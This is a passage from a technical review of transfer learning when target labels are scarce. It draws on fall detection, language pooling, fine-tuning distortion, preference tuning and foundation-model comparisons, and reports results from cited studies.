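Beating the target-only version doesn't mean that adaptation was worthwhile. InternVL scored 0.962 before it had seen any target labels and 0.954 after training on five clips per class. The target-only version scored 0.947, so source initialisation helped, but leaving the model alone would have been better still. These are the mean AUROCs of the source-initialised detectors:

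| Detector | No target labels | 5 per class | 10 per class | 20 per class | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.938 | 0.952 |
| LLaVA | 0.947 | 0.943 | 0.954 | 0.961 | 0.975 |
| InternVL | 0.962 | 0.954 | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| CLIP-temporal | 0.929 | 0.930 | 0.935 | 0.944 | 0.951 |
| VideoMAE | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.959 | 0.967 | 0.974 |
| Pose-TCN | 0.802 | 0.832 | 0.827 | 0.848 | 0.875 |

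At five clips per class, only the two weakest detectors, Qwen and Pose-TCN, clearly improved. At ten, all six scored above their unadapted versions, by 0.004 to 0.025. A home with five falls and a strong detector would therefore be better off adjusting the threshold rather than the weights. LLaVA's results suggest why the threshold matters so much with five clips per class. Source initialisation raised its balanced accuracy by 0.042, with an interval just above zero, but the effect on ranking was too small to be sure of.

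Subtracting the benefits in the first table from the scores in the second gives the target-only scores. With ten clips per class, every target-only detector did worse than the source-trained one that had seen no target labels. With twenty per class, Qwen, LLaVA and CLIP-temporal did better without the sources, and the other three did worse. With all the clips, all six did better without the sources. The eight source collections therefore helped about as much as twenty labelled falls and twenty non-falls, which would take about a year to film in a 50-bed home.

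Ryu and Jung didn't train a pooled model that included target clips, but 40 target clips among 960 would probably have changed the source-trained model only slightly. At ten and twenty clips per class, the source-initialised detectors beat both alternatives in all six cases.

### What 26 updates and 90 recording groups can establish

The fixed number of updates makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit would last with longer training. Suppose each update closes 3% of the remaining distance to the target optimum. After 26 updates, 45% of the original distance is left, so a model that started nearer is still ahead, even if both models would eventually reach the same optimum. Source training may therefore have provided a head start as well as knowledge that the target clips lacked. In the comparison that used all the clips, most detectors trained for longer and the benefits were smaller,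 but there were also more labels, so either difference could explain the smaller benefits.

The test data also have limited variety, because the 607 clips come from only 90 independent groups, such as one person, one place or one source video. Two of the nine collections supply 75 of these groups and the other seven supply 15. Three collections have only one group each. The study's intervals treat the test clips as fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty that comes from testing on so few groups.

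Results also differed between collections. At five clips per class, source initialisation helped Qwen on all nine collections, but it helped InternVL on four, hurt it on three and made no difference on two. None of the collections represents the frailty or mobility aids of care-home residents.

### The same comparison on graphs

A study of graphs avoids the problem with the fixed number of updates. The graph edit distance is the smallest number of changes to nodes and edges that turns one graph into another. Computing it exactly is slow, so researchers train networks to estimate it, using pairs of graphs whose distance they already know. In *Revisiting the Generalization of Neural Graph Edit Distance Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained 20 such methods on seven collections of graphs, most of them molecules. They then fine-tuned each method on five other collections, including proteins,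 social networks and program code. They compared each fine-tuned model with the same method trained from random weights on the same target pairs.

| Target pairs | Median reduction in error | Methods that improved | Best epoch from random weights | Best epoch after source training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42.9% | 18 of 20 | 153.5 | 28 |
| 500 | 14.4% | 19 of 20 | 234 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 6.2% | 17 of 20 | 254.5 | 79 |

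An epoch is one pass through the training data. The last two columns are medians over the 20 methods. Training stopped only when the validation error had not improved for many epochs, so the models that started from random weights had time to catch up. With 100 target pairs, they took about five times as long to train and still ended with much larger errors. Source training therefore made learning faster and also gave the models something they could not learn from 100 target pairs alone.

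The benefit probably looks larger here than it would for falls, because these networks were trained from scratch, whereas the target-only fall detectors started from useful pretrained features. The edit distance also has the same definition in every collection, which rules out concept shift. Even so, as is usual with pooling, a pooled model rarely beat one trained on a single collection when that collection was in the pool.

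### How full fine-tuning damages good features

Full fine-tuning often starts with good features and a new head with random weights. The head makes large errors at first, and training reduces some of them by changing features that were already good. Kumar and colleagues analyse this in a linear model that predicts v·Bx, where B turns the input x into features and v is the head. The gradient for B is a sum of terms proportional to the training inputs, so training changes B only in the directions those inputs span, as in the linear regression of Shachaf and colleagues. The head then adjusts to the changed features.

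As a small example, let x₁ be a person's downward speed in a daylight clip and x₂ the same speed in a dark clip, with x₂ = 0 in daylight clips and x₁ = 0 in dark ones. The correct output is x₁ + x₂. The model has one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and pretraining has found the right values, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the right head is v = 1. The home has labelled only daylight clips, where x₂ = 0, so b₂ never changes. Gradient descent with small steps keeps v² − b₁² constant and ends when vb₁ = 1.

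| Head at the start | Head at the end | b₁ at the end | Output for a dark clip with speed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| 1 (fitted first) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1.82 |

All three models are perfect on daylight clips, but only the one with a fitted head is also correct on dark ones. Stopping training early doesn't help, because the head's value rises from 0 to 0.79 or falls from 2 to 1.82, and never reaches 1.

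The remedy is to fit the head on frozen features first and then fine-tune the whole model. Practitioners had used this two-step method before 2022, and Kumar and colleagues tested whether it protects accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. In one of their ten tests, they trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. The table gives mean accuracies in percent.

| Method | Images like the training set | Images from elsewhere |
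|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Train only the head | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Fit the head, then fine-tune everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Even when the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose when to stop training, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for training the head alone. On one animal dataset, fitting the head before full fine-tuning made the features move about a twentieth as far. Full fine-tuning beat training the head alone on two tests whose images closely resembled the training set, and it can also do better when the pretrained features are poor.

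Their training sets had from 20,000 to over a million images, so the damage came from conditions missing from the training data rather than too few labels. Twenty labelled falls from a few rooms in one home will leave out many more conditions. But a source-initialised fall detector keeps the head it learned from the sources, because the classes are the same. That may be why VideoMAE lost almost nothing when Ryu and Jung fine-tuned all of it on ten clips.

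*A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) studies a shared model that one site adapts for itself. It proves that, if the shared features are perfect, fitting the head first leaves the average loss over all sites no higher than plain fine-tuning does. *FACT* (2026) argues for training only the head in most cases where an algorithm picks which examples to label, because those examples are often unusual.

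Fitting the head before fine-tuning can leave some error when the target depends on a feature that pretraining missed. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, consider a target that depends on several known features and one new one. A head fitted first gives the known features the wrong weights to compensate for the missing one, and the fine-tuning that follows doesn't reach zero error on new data. They instead update the head much faster than the inner layer throughout training, so the head keeps readjusting while the network learns the new feature.

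They prove that this works with a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs, however many features the network already has. The proof assumes noise-free labels, perpendicular features and a head that adjusts instantly. A network with thousands of inputs still needs on the order of thousands of examples, so twenty falls are unlikely to teach it a feature it lacks.

### When the target labels cover only some classes

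In its first week in a home, a detector may record thousands of non-fall clips and no falls. Fine-tuning on those clips would train it never to raise an alarm. In a standard classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to a wrong class's score equals the probability the model assigns to that class. That probability is always positive, so every update on non-fall clips lowers the score for falls.

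Tu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Transfer*, measured the damage on pictures of 65 kinds of object in different styles, such as photographs and clip art. They trained on one style, fine-tuned on another with labels for only 30 of the 65 kinds, and tested on all of them. These are mean accuracies in percent over six pairs of styles:

| Method | All 65 classes | The 35 missing classes |
|---|---|---|
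| Source model, unchanged | 63.9 | 65.7 |
| Fine-tune everything | 53.5 | 22.4 |
| Fit the head, then fine-tune everything | 50.0 | 15.6 |
| Freeze the head, fine-tune the features | 64.3 | 43.4 |
| Fine-tune everything, then average its predictions with the source model's | 67.5 | 50.9 |
| Best combination of methods | 72.0 | 66.5 |

The remedy for distorted features made matters worse when the target labels lacked some classes, because its first step trains the head, which learns to ignore those classes. Freezing the head helped, and the best combination of methods also penalised changes in the missing classes' scores, kept the features from collapsing into a few dimensions, and averaged updates from random subsets of the labelled classes.

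Fine-tuning on a few target labels can reduce accuracy on classes missing from those labels, even when average accuracy barely changes. At 21 new camera-trap sites, fine-tuning on past images changed overall accuracy on later images only from 35.7% to 35.4%, but accuracy on species missing from the local labels fell from 26.4% to 1.9%. In another test, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the harmless members of six pairs of similar-looking fungi. The share of toxic fungi it missed rose from 46.7% to 96.7%, and their own method reduced this only to 83.3%.

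Keeping the source data in the training set doesn't solve this. Banatt, Rajendran and Packer (2023), in *Target Domain Data induces Negative Transfer in Mixed Domain Training*, coloured handwritten digits red or green and tested networks on green ones. A network trained on red digits from 5 to 9 recognised green digits from 5 to 9 with 97.2% accuracy. When the training set also included green digits from 0 to 4, accuracy on the green digits from 5 to 9 fell to zero, because the network had learned that green means a digit below 5. Colour was a false clue, like the scanner mark in the two-hospital example.

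The first network had a slightly easier task because it only had to choose among five digits. That doesn't explain most of the loss, since a network trained on all ten red digits still classified green ones with 96.2% accuracy. Accuracy also fell in all 12 tests on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and in 11 of 12 on another set of photographs. Methods designed to ignore the dataset of origin didn't prevent the drop. It began to shrink once the missing classes had about 5% to 20% as many target examples as source examples. A home that wants to pool its own non-fall clips with public clips of falls should therefore wait until it can include some falls of its own.

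### Preference tuning of language models

Developers tune language models on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested what happens when those pairs come from one domain and the model is used in another. In their hardest case, the pairs compared summaries of Reddit posts, and the target domain was news articles, which had reference summaries but no preference pairs.

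Karouzos and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. A second language model preferred the tuned model's summaries to human-written ones for 89.9% of Reddit posts but only 58.1% of news articles. With GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, the figures were 62.6% for Reddit and 58.8% for news. Karouzos and colleagues count GRPO's smaller gap as greater robustness, but the two methods did almost equally well on news.

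Synthetic target labels helped much more. A larger model wrote a summary of each news article, and the researchers marked it as better than the human one. DPO on these pairs raised the win rate on news to 78.5%, and ordinary fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries reached 83.4%. When the larger model summarised Reddit posts instead, DPO reached only 62.9% on news, so about 16 of the 20 points gained by DPO came from using target articles rather than from the larger model's writing. A tenth of the synthetic data worked about as well, with 77.1% for DPO and 83.7% for fine-tuning.

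The win rates probably overstate the improvement, because the training pairs marked machine-written summaries as better than human ones and the judge then compared the same two kinds of text. Karouzos and colleagues checked the judge's ratings against people's only on a different task, question answering. The summaries also became repetitive, with about 10% following a stock pattern that opened with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human summaries.

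One result goes against source initialisation. A model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries and then on news summaries had a win rate of 35.2% on news, compared with 54.9% for a model fine-tuned on news summaries alone. The reverse order gave 56.4%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the late switch to news made the model lose summarising skills it had learned from Reddit, but this doesn't explain why it did worse than a model that had never seen Reddit. The result is weak evidence against training on the sources first, because it comes from one model and one pair of domains, but it gives builders a reason to train a target-only model as well, even when target labels are few.

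## Dropping, down-weighting or keeping the other datasets when target labels are plentiful

A 50-bed care home that films 20 falls a year would need fifty years to collect a thousand of them. Other projects can label a thousand examples in days. In *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) estimate that one native speaker can label 500 news articles in a working day. With this many target labels, the other datasets have less to add, and keeping them in the training loss can make the model worse. The simplest response is to drop them, but a builder can also keep using them while limiting the bias they add.

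### Pooling across African languages

Vangala and colleagues measured when pooling stops helping in 28 combinations of language and task. They sorted news articles by topic in 16 languages and tweets by sentiment in 12. Their linear classifier scores each class by a weighted sum of the frequencies of short character sequences in the text. It has no pretrained parts and trains in under a minute on two processor cores. For each language, they trained it on 25, 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 or all of the target labels, both alone and together with the full training sets of every other language for that task.

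With 25 labels, pooling raised the mean macro-F1 for news by 0.20. The gain shrank to 0.09 with 100 labels, 0.03 with 400 and 0.004 with 800. With all the labels (608 to 3,309 articles, depending on the language), the average effect was about zero, and pooling hurt 9 of the 16 languages. These are the macro-F1 scores for three of them:

| Language | No labels, pooled | 100 labels, alone | 100 labels, pooled | 400 labels, alone | 400 labels, pooled | All labels, alone | All labels, pooled |
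|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.888 | 0.725 | 0.900 | 0.833 | 0.924 | 0.888 | 0.941 |
| isiXhosa | 0.372 | 0.497 | 0.615 | 0.717 | 0.719 | 0.868 | 0.819 |
| Hausa | 0.384 | 0.736 | 0.696 | 0.837 | 0.802 | 0.877 | 0.846 |

Pooling stops helping at a few hundred target labels on average, but this crossover ranges from below 100 to above 1,000 depending on the language. Nigerian Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English, and the pool contains 3,309 English articles. With no Pidgin labels, the pooled classifier matched one trained only on all 1,060 Pidgin articles, and it scored 0.053 higher than that classifier when it was trained on those articles too. For isiXhosa, pooling helped a lot with 100 labels, made no difference with 400 and lowered the score by 0.049 with all 1,032, although the pool includes five other Bantu languages. For Hausa, pooling lowered the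 score even with 100 labels.

Five of the six languages whose own classifiers scored lowest gained from pooling when all their labels were used. Among the other ten, only Nigerian Pidgin did. Some of this pattern may be chance, because a language whose own classifier scored low by chance would also appear to gain. On a test set of 300 articles, a score near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02, so many of the differences for individual languages are too small to rely on.

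Pooling helped less with sentiment. It added 0.08 with 25 labels and nothing by 800, and it hurt 8 of the 12 languages when all the labels were available. In 11 of the 12, classifiers trained only on the target language were still improving at the full training size (14,172 tweets for Hausa). The crossover marks only where the other languages stop helping, so a language past it may still need thousands more labels of its own.

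### Shared words and false transfer

To find out which languages help which, Vangala and colleagues also trained on each language separately and tested on every other. They scored each pair by how much of the possible improvement the source language delivered:

share recovered = (transferred score − majority score) / (own score − majority score).

The majority score comes from always guessing the most common label, and the own score comes from training on all the target's labels. The median share of the gap between them that training on another language recovered was 13% for news and 4% for sentiment. Training on English recovered 92% for Nigerian Pidgin. Training on Tigrinya recovered 68% for Amharic, and training on Amharic recovered 60% for Tigrinya. These are the only two languages in the news data written in the Ge'ez script. Some Bantu pairs also did well, which the researchers attributed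 to shared loanwords and place names. Belonging to the same language family did not help by itself. Hausa, Somali and Oromo are all Afroasiatic, but training on Hausa did not help with the other two.

Class frequencies can make transfer look better than it is. A classifier trained on Xitsonga tweets appeared to recover 74% of the Amharic sentiment score of a classifier trained on all 5,984 Amharic tweets. Yet it could recognise hardly anything in an Amharic tweet, because Xitsonga is written in the Latin alphabet and Amharic is not. It mostly predicted "negative", and 67% of the Amharic test tweets are negative. Labelling every test tweet negative gives a macro-F1 of 0.27, two-thirds of the 0.40 that the classifier trained on Amharic reached.

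The same effect inflates the measured benefit of pooling. Only 52% of the Amharic training tweets are neutral, but a classifier trained on a small number of tweets learns to favour that label and does badly on the test tweets, which are mostly negative. With 100 labels, pooling raised the score for Amharic sentiment by 0.27. The mean gain over all 12 languages was 0.05, and without Amharic it was 0.03. A builder can detect false transfer by comparing every score with the score from always guessing the same label.

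The losses from pooling with all the labels probably overstate the harm it would do in other projects. Vangala and colleagues weighted every article equally, so isiXhosa made up less than 5% of the pooled data used to train its classifier. They also chose that classifier's character sequences from the other languages only, so it couldn't use sequences found only in isiXhosa, however many isiXhosa labels it had. A pretrained language model would probably need far fewer labels. Vangala and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a large model reached about 93% of its fully trained performance on the same news data with ten examples per topic.

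### Capacity and compromise

A linear classifier has one weight per character sequence for each topic, and in a pooled model all languages share that weight. Suppose a sequence indicates sports news in isiXhosa, where its best weight is +1, but counts against sports in the other languages, where its best weight is −1. If it occurs 1,000 times in isiXhosa and 20,000 times elsewhere, least squares gives it a weight of −0.90, which is almost right for the other languages but has the wrong sign for isiXhosa. When isiXhosa labels are few, the shared weights are still useful because most of them are better than a guess. When labels are plentiful, a classifier trained only on isiXhosa could learn accurate weights for it, which the pooled model can't do because its weights must also fit the other languages.

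A model with more capacity can learn that the sequence means different things in isiXhosa and Hausa texts. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the best possible general model, when its input identifies the task, has the same error as the best possible single-task model. Any difference between them in practice must come from a constraint, such as limited capacity or too little data.

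The general model's input has to indicate which dataset it comes from. An article's words reveal its language, so a large enough network needs no separate identifier. But if two care homes label identical scenes by opposite rules, the model also needs the home's identity as an input, however large it is.

Experiments with robots fit this explanation. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled demonstrations from many types of robot. On four of five small datasets, the pooled model RT-1-X outperformed the methods developed for each robot. On the large datasets, it did no better than the same kind of network trained on one robot's data, which the paper interprets as underfitting. A larger pooled model, RT-2-X, beat both. Its size may not be the only reason, since it also builds on a network pretrained on web images and text.

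Even a small shared model can match or outperform specialised ones. Ozkan and Boix (2023), in *Multi-domain improves out-of-distribution and data-limited scenarios for medical image analysis*, trained an 18-layer network to recognise organs. On CT images taken from three directions, one network for all directions was as accurate as a separate network for each. On a more varied collection of X-rays, ultrasound and other scans, with 6,324 images for training and validation, the shared network was about 10% more accurate. A kidney has the same label in every type of scan, so labels rarely conflict across the datasets. The capacity a pooled model needs therefore depends on how much the datasets conflict as well as on how many there are.

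Where a general model does score lower than specialists, the gap can be small enough to accept. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) trained language models with under a billion parameters to identify relations between people, places and things in general and literary text. The specialist for general text averaged 0.772, and the one for literary text averaged 0.789. A single model trained on both kinds of text scored about two points lower than each specialist, but a company that handles both would have only one model to maintain.

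### Foundation models against tuned specialists

A foundation model is a network pretrained on a very large collection of data, usually without task labels, so that others can fine-tune it for many tasks. Several scientific fields now have their own. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested whether these field-specific models beat models trained from scratch on the target's labels.

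Xu and colleagues started with standard convolutional networks for DNA and satellite images. These networks slide small filters along the input. For each task, they searched automatically for the width of each filter and the spacing between its points, then tuned the training settings. For forecasting, they used linear autoregression, which predicts a series from a weighted sum of its past values.

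| Field | Tasks | Measure | Best foundation model | Tuned specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 18 | Mean score, higher is better | 0.725 | 0.761 |
| Satellite images | 9 | Mean score, higher is better | 78.80 | 77.85 |
| Forecasting | 28 | Mean error, lower is better | 0.538 | 0.551 |

The forecasting specialist had at most 513 parameters, while the best foundation model had 5 million. When trained on 20% of the training data, the specialists lost to only one foundation model in satellite imaging, one in forecasting and two in genomics.

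These results compare whole workflows, so they don't isolate the value of pretraining. The specialists for DNA and satellite images had an architecture search for every task, whereas each foundation model had a fixed architecture. For the DNA foundation models, Xu and colleagues also used published scores instead of tuning the models themselves.

*Cryo-Bench* (Kaushik, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) shows how much tuning matters when mapping glaciers, lakes and sea ice. Across six datasets, a U-Net, a standard convolutional network for labelling each pixel, averaged 69.3% when trained from scratch. The best of 13 foundation models reached 67.9% with its features frozen. Four foundation models overtook the U-Net when the researchers fine-tuned the whole networks and chose a learning rate for each. Pretraining also made the models less dependent on labels. With a tenth of the labels, the foundation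 models with frozen features kept 92.5% of their accuracy on average, while the U-Net kept 86.1%.

Other satellite results are also mixed. With all the training data, *Now We Know?* (2026) found that foundation models scored about three points higher than a U-Net at mapping floods and small mines, but one point lower at mapping burn scars. It used the best result from many configurations of each foundation model, which favours those models.

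Comparing a model with and without pretraining can also overstate how much pretraining helps. In *DNA Language Models*, Karpinsky, Mozziconacci and Delcey (2026) found that DNABERT-2, a transformer with 117 million parameters, averaged 66.9 on 28 tasks with pretraining and 46.0 without. Pretraining barely changed the scores of two convolutional networks, which averaged 57.8 and 61.1. The 21-point difference for DNABERT-2 mostly reflects how badly that architecture learns from small datasets. Pretrained DNABERT-2 led the better convolutional network by 5.8 points, and about four-fifths of that lead came from five tasks that involve predicting where proteins bind to human DNA. On the other 23 tasks, the two models were close on average.

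In time-series classification, *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compared seven pretrained models with randomly initialised versions of the same networks. Pretraining raised accuracy by 2.6 points on average, and the pretrained version did better in 127 of 183 comparisons, but after correction for multiple tests the gain was significant for only one of the seven models. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) found that a foundation model for retinal images outperformed models pretrained on everyday photographs in only one of four tasks, grading diabetic eye disease, which was also the hardest.

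Some of the benefit of pretraining doesn't require other datasets. *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining* (2025) pretrained a network on the inputs of its own task, without using the labels. At finding genes, this network did better with 25% of the data than a network trained from scratch did with all of it.

The case for pretraining is clearer when labels are scarce. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which teams fine-tuned models on 21, 23 or 200 labelled cases from India or the United States, and the organisers tested them on Danish patients. On each of the three tasks, the best pretrained model beat a supervised model trained on data like the test data. None of these models was close to clinical use. Among those pretrained only on the competition's scans, the best at outlining brain tumours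 had an overlap score of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Published rankings are a weak basis for choosing between a foundation model and a specialist. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found 47 cases in which papers reported scores at least five points apart for what appeared to be the same model and benchmark. Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) tested 100 models under one protocol in *geo-eval-harness*. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped in 73% of comparisons between two of the ten best classifiers on one dataset. A builder with plentiful labels should therefore also train a well-tuned specialist, particularly since it may be much cheaper to run.

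### Giving source examples less weight

The most direct alternative to dropping the sources is to multiply their part of the loss by a weight w:

total loss = target loss + w × source loss,

where each part is a sum over examples. The pool for isiXhosa has 1,032 target articles and 20,702 others. With w = 1, the target articles carry 5% of the total weight. With w = 0.05 they carry half, and with w = 0.005 they carry 91%. A builder can train at several values and keep the one with the best score on held-out target data. Including 0 and 1 in the search covers dropping the sources and ordinary pooling.

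Each source can also have its own weight. For Nigerian Pidgin, English might keep a weight of 1 while the remote languages get weights near 0. Fifteen separate weights are too many to tune by trial and error, so grouping the languages first, for example by script and shared vocabulary, is more practical.

The weight w can also change during training. If it falls from 1 to 0, the model begins as a pooled one and ends as a source-initialised one. This may be worth doing even when target labels are fairly plentiful, since source initialisation still helped some of Ryu and Jung's fall detectors when all the target clips were used.

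### Borrowing only as many examples as help

Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin (2025), in *When to Transfer*, automate the decision for linear models. Their method works as follows:

1. Fit one ridge regression to the target examples and another to the source examples.
2. Take a batch of source examples. Use the two fits to estimate how much the target error would fall if the batch joined the target data, allowing for both the lower noise and the added bias.
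3. Subtract a small multiple of that estimate's standard deviation.
4. Accept the batch if the result is still positive. With several sources, consider a batch from each and take the most promising.
5. Repeat until no batch passes or the sources run out.

In simulations with 50 coefficients, the method used many source examples when source and target were similar and none when they were very different. On two real datasets its gains were small, and its main benefit was avoiding the losses from full pooling. It needed about 50 target examples for validation.

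The theoretical guarantee against negative transfer doesn't cover the version that Cherkaoui and colleagues recommend. The proof requires subtracting about 4.4 standard deviations in step 3 to limit the risk of a harmful choice to 5%. In their experiments they subtracted 0.01, because the strict rule makes too little use of the other datasets.

The method either uses a source example at full weight or drops it. In the earlier one-number calculation, this was less efficient than keeping every example at a low weight. However, it makes the number of borrowed examples easy to understand and limit.

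Cherkaoui and colleagues also show how closely such methods are related. With suitable settings, several of them produce coefficients of the form

Wθ_S + (I − W)θ_T,

where θ_S and θ_T are the source and target estimates and the matrix W sets how much of the source remains in each direction. In their method, W depends on the number of borrowed examples. For a model that starts from the source and takes k gradient steps on the target, W shrinks with every step, as the source's weight did in the one-number example, and fastest in the directions where the target inputs vary most. If a step closes a tenth of the gap in one direction and a hundredth in another, then after 23 steps the source keeps 9% of the weight in the first direction and 79% in the second.

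### Averaging the predictions of several models

A builder who can't tell which sources are similar enough can fit several models and average them. *Sufficiency-Principled Transfer Learning via Model Averaging* (Zhang, Liu and Zhang, 2025) develops this approach for linear regression. Each candidate model uses a different threshold for how far a source's coefficients may lie from the target's. A looser threshold admits more data but also more bias. The method weights the candidates by how well they fit the target, with a penalty that favours using every source that is similar enough.

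Averaging protects against a bad candidate, which can't ruin the result unless it gets a large weight. It can also use sources that help only in combination because their biases cancel.

The same idea works for neural networks if the builder averages the predictions of a target-only model and a source-trained model. Each model keeps its full capacity, so training requires no compromise between source and target data, but both models must run on every input. Averaging also helped in tests by Tu and colleagues, where the target labels lacked some classes.

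### One trunk with a head for each site

When sites agree on what to look for but not on how to label it, they can share a representation, often called the trunk, while each site has its own head. Every clip passes through the trunk and then its own site's head, and its loss updates both. Every site's clips therefore help train the shared features, but a site that counts people already on the floor can weight those features differently from one that doesn't. Fifty heads on 3,072 features would together have about 154,000 parameters, far fewer than a single video network.

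A home with few labels would get a very noisy head. The usual remedy is to write the head for site j as u + v_j, where u is common to all sites and v_j is a correction, and to add a penalty ρ‖v_j‖² to the loss. Every site has the same head when ρ is very large, and each fits its own when ρ = 0. For the single number in the earlier care-home example, using squared error gives the mean of a site's n labels a weight of n/(n + ρ) and the common value the remaining weight. If ρ is 100, the site's own mean gets 17% of the weight in a home with 20 labels and 91% in a home with 1,000. A new home without labels can start with u alone.

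Separate heads help little if all the sites relate inputs to labels in the same way, as the four medical centres in the antibiotic study seem to have done. They would not help the African-language classifier either, because it has no trunk. Its features are character frequencies, so giving each language an entirely separate head would be the same as training the languages separately.

### Averaging the weights of two networks

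A builder can also combine a general network with its fine-tuned version by averaging their parameters:

θ = (1 − α) θ_general + α θ_fine-tuned.

*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Onda, Bailey and Farrell, 2026) cites WiSE-FT, a 2022 method that uses this average to recover some of the robustness lost in fine-tuning. The method produces a single network, so predictions take no more compute than before, and trying different values of α requires testing but no further training.

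Averaging the parameters of two models is the same as averaging their predictions if the models are linear, but not if they are neural networks. Two networks have to be closely related for parameter averaging to work. If they were trained separately, they might store the same features in a different order, and the average would scramble them. Starting one network's training from the other's parameters usually avoids this.

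Unlike stopping fine-tuning early, interpolation moves every parameter back by the same fraction of its change, including those that the target data had determined well. It can therefore reduce accuracy on the target while improving results elsewhere, so judging whether a given α is worthwhile requires testing on both.

### What specialising costs elsewhere

Training on the target alone does nothing to preserve performance on anything else. To measure how much performance is lost, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-1.7B on questions from finance, medicine or law. They measured general skills by the mean score on three tests of knowledge, common sense and science. The table includes their own method, SSTD, which aims to reduce this loss.

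| Domain | Target score, original | Target score, fine-tuned | Target score, SSTD | General skills, original | General skills, fine-tuned | General skills, SSTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 34.2 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 57.8 | 50.4 | 55.2 |
| Medicine | 63.2 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 58.1 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
| Law | 69.4 | 82.0 | 80.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 | 58.4 |

The general tests are multiple-choice, mostly with four options, so guessing would score about 25. Fine-tuning on finance removed more than a fifth of the model's score above that level. The original model's general score varies from 57.8 to 59.3 across the three rows, although it should be the same model on the same tests, so differences of about a point mean little. The losses from fine-tuning are much larger, at 5.8 to 7.4 points.

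SSTD first fine-tunes a copy of the model, giving extra weight to words that had low probability under the original and penalising large departures from the original's predictions. The original model then generates answers, and training moves its next-word probabilities towards those of the copy. SSTD recovered about five points of general skill, lost about two on the target and took 1.7 times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning. The pattern was similar for smaller and larger Qwen3 models and for two models from Google's Gemma family.

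Mixing general examples into the training data is a more familiar remedy. Because these examples stay in the loss, they keep pulling the model back towards its old behaviour, which is an advantage here. Li and colleagues point out that such examples directly protect only the skills they cover, and few builders have the data that originally trained the model.

A builder who decides when to stop training by looking only at target performance can miss this loss. Onda and colleagues fine-tuned networks that match images to text and tracked their abilities during training. In one run on bird photographs, the ability to match new species to descriptions that omitted the species' names peaked around epoch 20. Recognition of the training species by name was best at epoch 60, when the ability to match new species had already declined. The peaks came in a different order in other runs, so no single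 number of epochs is safe to copy. Testing each checkpoint on a few tasks outside the target would reveal the decline.

Specialists can also fail on cases that a general model would have learned from another dataset. When Ozkan and Boix removed all images of an organ in one type of scan from the training data, the specialist for that scan could not recognise the organ, but the shared network, which had seen it in other types of scan, sometimes could. In a similar test with handwritten digits, giving the specialists up to five times as many images restored their accuracy on combinations of digit and background they had seen, but not on the missing ones.

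How much forgetting matters depends on where the model will run. A care home loses nothing if its detector can no longer recognise falls on construction sites, but it may need a rarely used skill that the detector has lost when it installs new cameras or admits the first resident with a walking frame. Keeping the original weights requires only storage, and a specialisation trained as a low-rank adapter can be switched off. A company that serves both the target and other users can then send each request to the appropriate version, if it can tell which requests come from the target.

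## Choosing what the representation is pretrained on

A care home with twenty labelled falls also records thousands of hours of unlabelled video. A network can learn features from such data before it is trained on any labels. Even the target-only detectors in Ryu and Jung's experiments started from parts that others had pretrained on general collections. Anyone who can run the pretraining, or choose between two pretrained networks, has to decide whether the pretraining data should be as varied as possible or mainly resemble the target.

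Pretraining data usually influence the final model only through its initial weights, as source data do in a source-initialised model. The choice of pretraining data therefore matters most when the builder freezes the features and trains only a head.

### Why varied pretraining can make a head need more labels

In *The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) study this choice for contrastive learning, one way of pretraining without labels. The network receives two altered copies of each image, such as different crops, and learns to give them similar features while giving other images different ones. The builder then fits a linear head to the frozen features.

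In their theoretical model, each dataset has some features that it shares with all the others and some that are private to it. In fall videos, for example, the outline of a human body might be a shared feature, while the way a wheelchair tips might be private to care homes. A private feature helps distinguish images in only one dataset, so pretraining on a varied mixture gives it less weight.

Suppose every dataset has 10 shared and 10 private features, and the squared weights in the representation sum to at most 20. A network pretrained only on the target's images gives each of its 20 features a weight of 1. A network pretrained on an even mixture of 20 datasets also gives the 10 shared features a weight of 1, which leaves 10 units of squared weight for 200 private features. Each of those gets a squared weight of 0.05, or a weight of about 0.22.

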